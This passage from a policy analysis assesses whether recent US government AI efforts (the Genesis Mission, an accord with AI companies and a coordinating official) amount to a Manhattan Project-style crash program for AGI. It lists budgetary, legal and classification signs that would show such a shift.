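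Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Under the order, the term covers any AI the government uses, not just superintelligence as researchers mean it. ExecutiveGov, for example, describes a university project that "will use SI" to extract rare-earth elements. Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. If they define the term as broadly as agencies now use it, the definition will be no use for judging when a program to build superintelligence has succeeded.

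### The six questions

The Genesis Mission resembles the clean energy calls much more than the Manhattan Project. Whether the science is ready depends on the challenge. AI already helps researchers design molecules and write software, but nobody knows how soon it could solve the remaining problems of fusion. Even the data need much work. Gil says that a dataset available for download is not necessarily usable by AI, and his teams have so far prepared hundreds of datasets.

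The mission has no single definable goal. Its list of challenges grew from 26 in February to 33 by July, and now includes designing weapon parts and searching old space data. Gil's overall aim is to double within ten years the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion Americans spend on research each year, but there is no agreed way to measure this. At a meeting in November, he and two laboratory directors declined to judge the mission by any single result, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This is sensible for a research program with many users, but it also means that nobody will be able to say for certain that the mission has failed.

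The platform does better on the question of customers, because government laboratories and the universities they work with will use it and don't need it to make a profit. But a new battery or reactor designed with its help would still need a private buyer.

Funding has been modest and insecure from year to year. Gil runs the Energy Department's part, but the order doesn't let him spend the Pentagon's money or direct NSF. Most awards go to teams that proposed their own research.

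Oversight is also ordinary. The annual report goes to the president rather than Congress, but Congress controls the budget and has already used that power to change the mission.

The mission has followed the usual course of calls for a new Manhattan Project. An existing department got the work, and Congress preferred existing offices to the new one the president wanted. Research may benefit, as cancer research did, but the mission isn't the AGI program the 2024 commission recommended.

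Only the questions about authority and oversight apply to the accord and the Force, because neither is a program to build anything. Under the accord, the companies remain in charge and choose their own auditors. Clayton can bring officials together and make recommendations, but Trump announced no budget for him and no power over the companies.

### Signs of a real crash program

A move toward a crash program for AGI would probably show first in the budget, as a multiyear appropriation of tens of billions of dollars a year for building the most advanced AI systems. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would take roughly a hundred times the request for the AI office. Congress could hide some of the money in secret budgets, as its leaders did in 1944, but the data centers, power plants and chip orders would be hard to hide.

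Compulsory powers over the companies would be another sign, depending on how the government used them. A law making the accord's audits mandatory would be regulation, and might slow the work down. A crash program would need orders that direct the work, such as giving one project first claim on chips, or requiring companies to hand over their models or merge their research teams. Warp Speed used priority ratings for supplies without taking over the drug companies, so ratings alone would not prove much.

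Clayton's report could recommend creating a post that gives one person the power to sign contracts, move money between technical approaches and overrule the agencies. Those powers would matter, but a new title alone would mean little. Washington has had many "czars", and Reuters has already called Clayton one.

Classification is the easiest sign to misread. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, already does classified AI work as part of the Genesis Mission (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*), but it would classify much of its work anyway. A much stronger sign would be the government classifying research that companies and universities now do in the open, or requiring their staff to get security clearances.

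Ordinary programs have shown each of these signs separately. For example, the National Cancer Institute had its own growing appropriation, and the director of ARPA-E has unusual freedom to choose projects. Large sums for building AI, combined with the power to direct the companies, would be much stronger evidence, but as of late November 2026 the government had announced neither. It might introduce them one at a time, though, as Roosevelt approved the bomb in steps.
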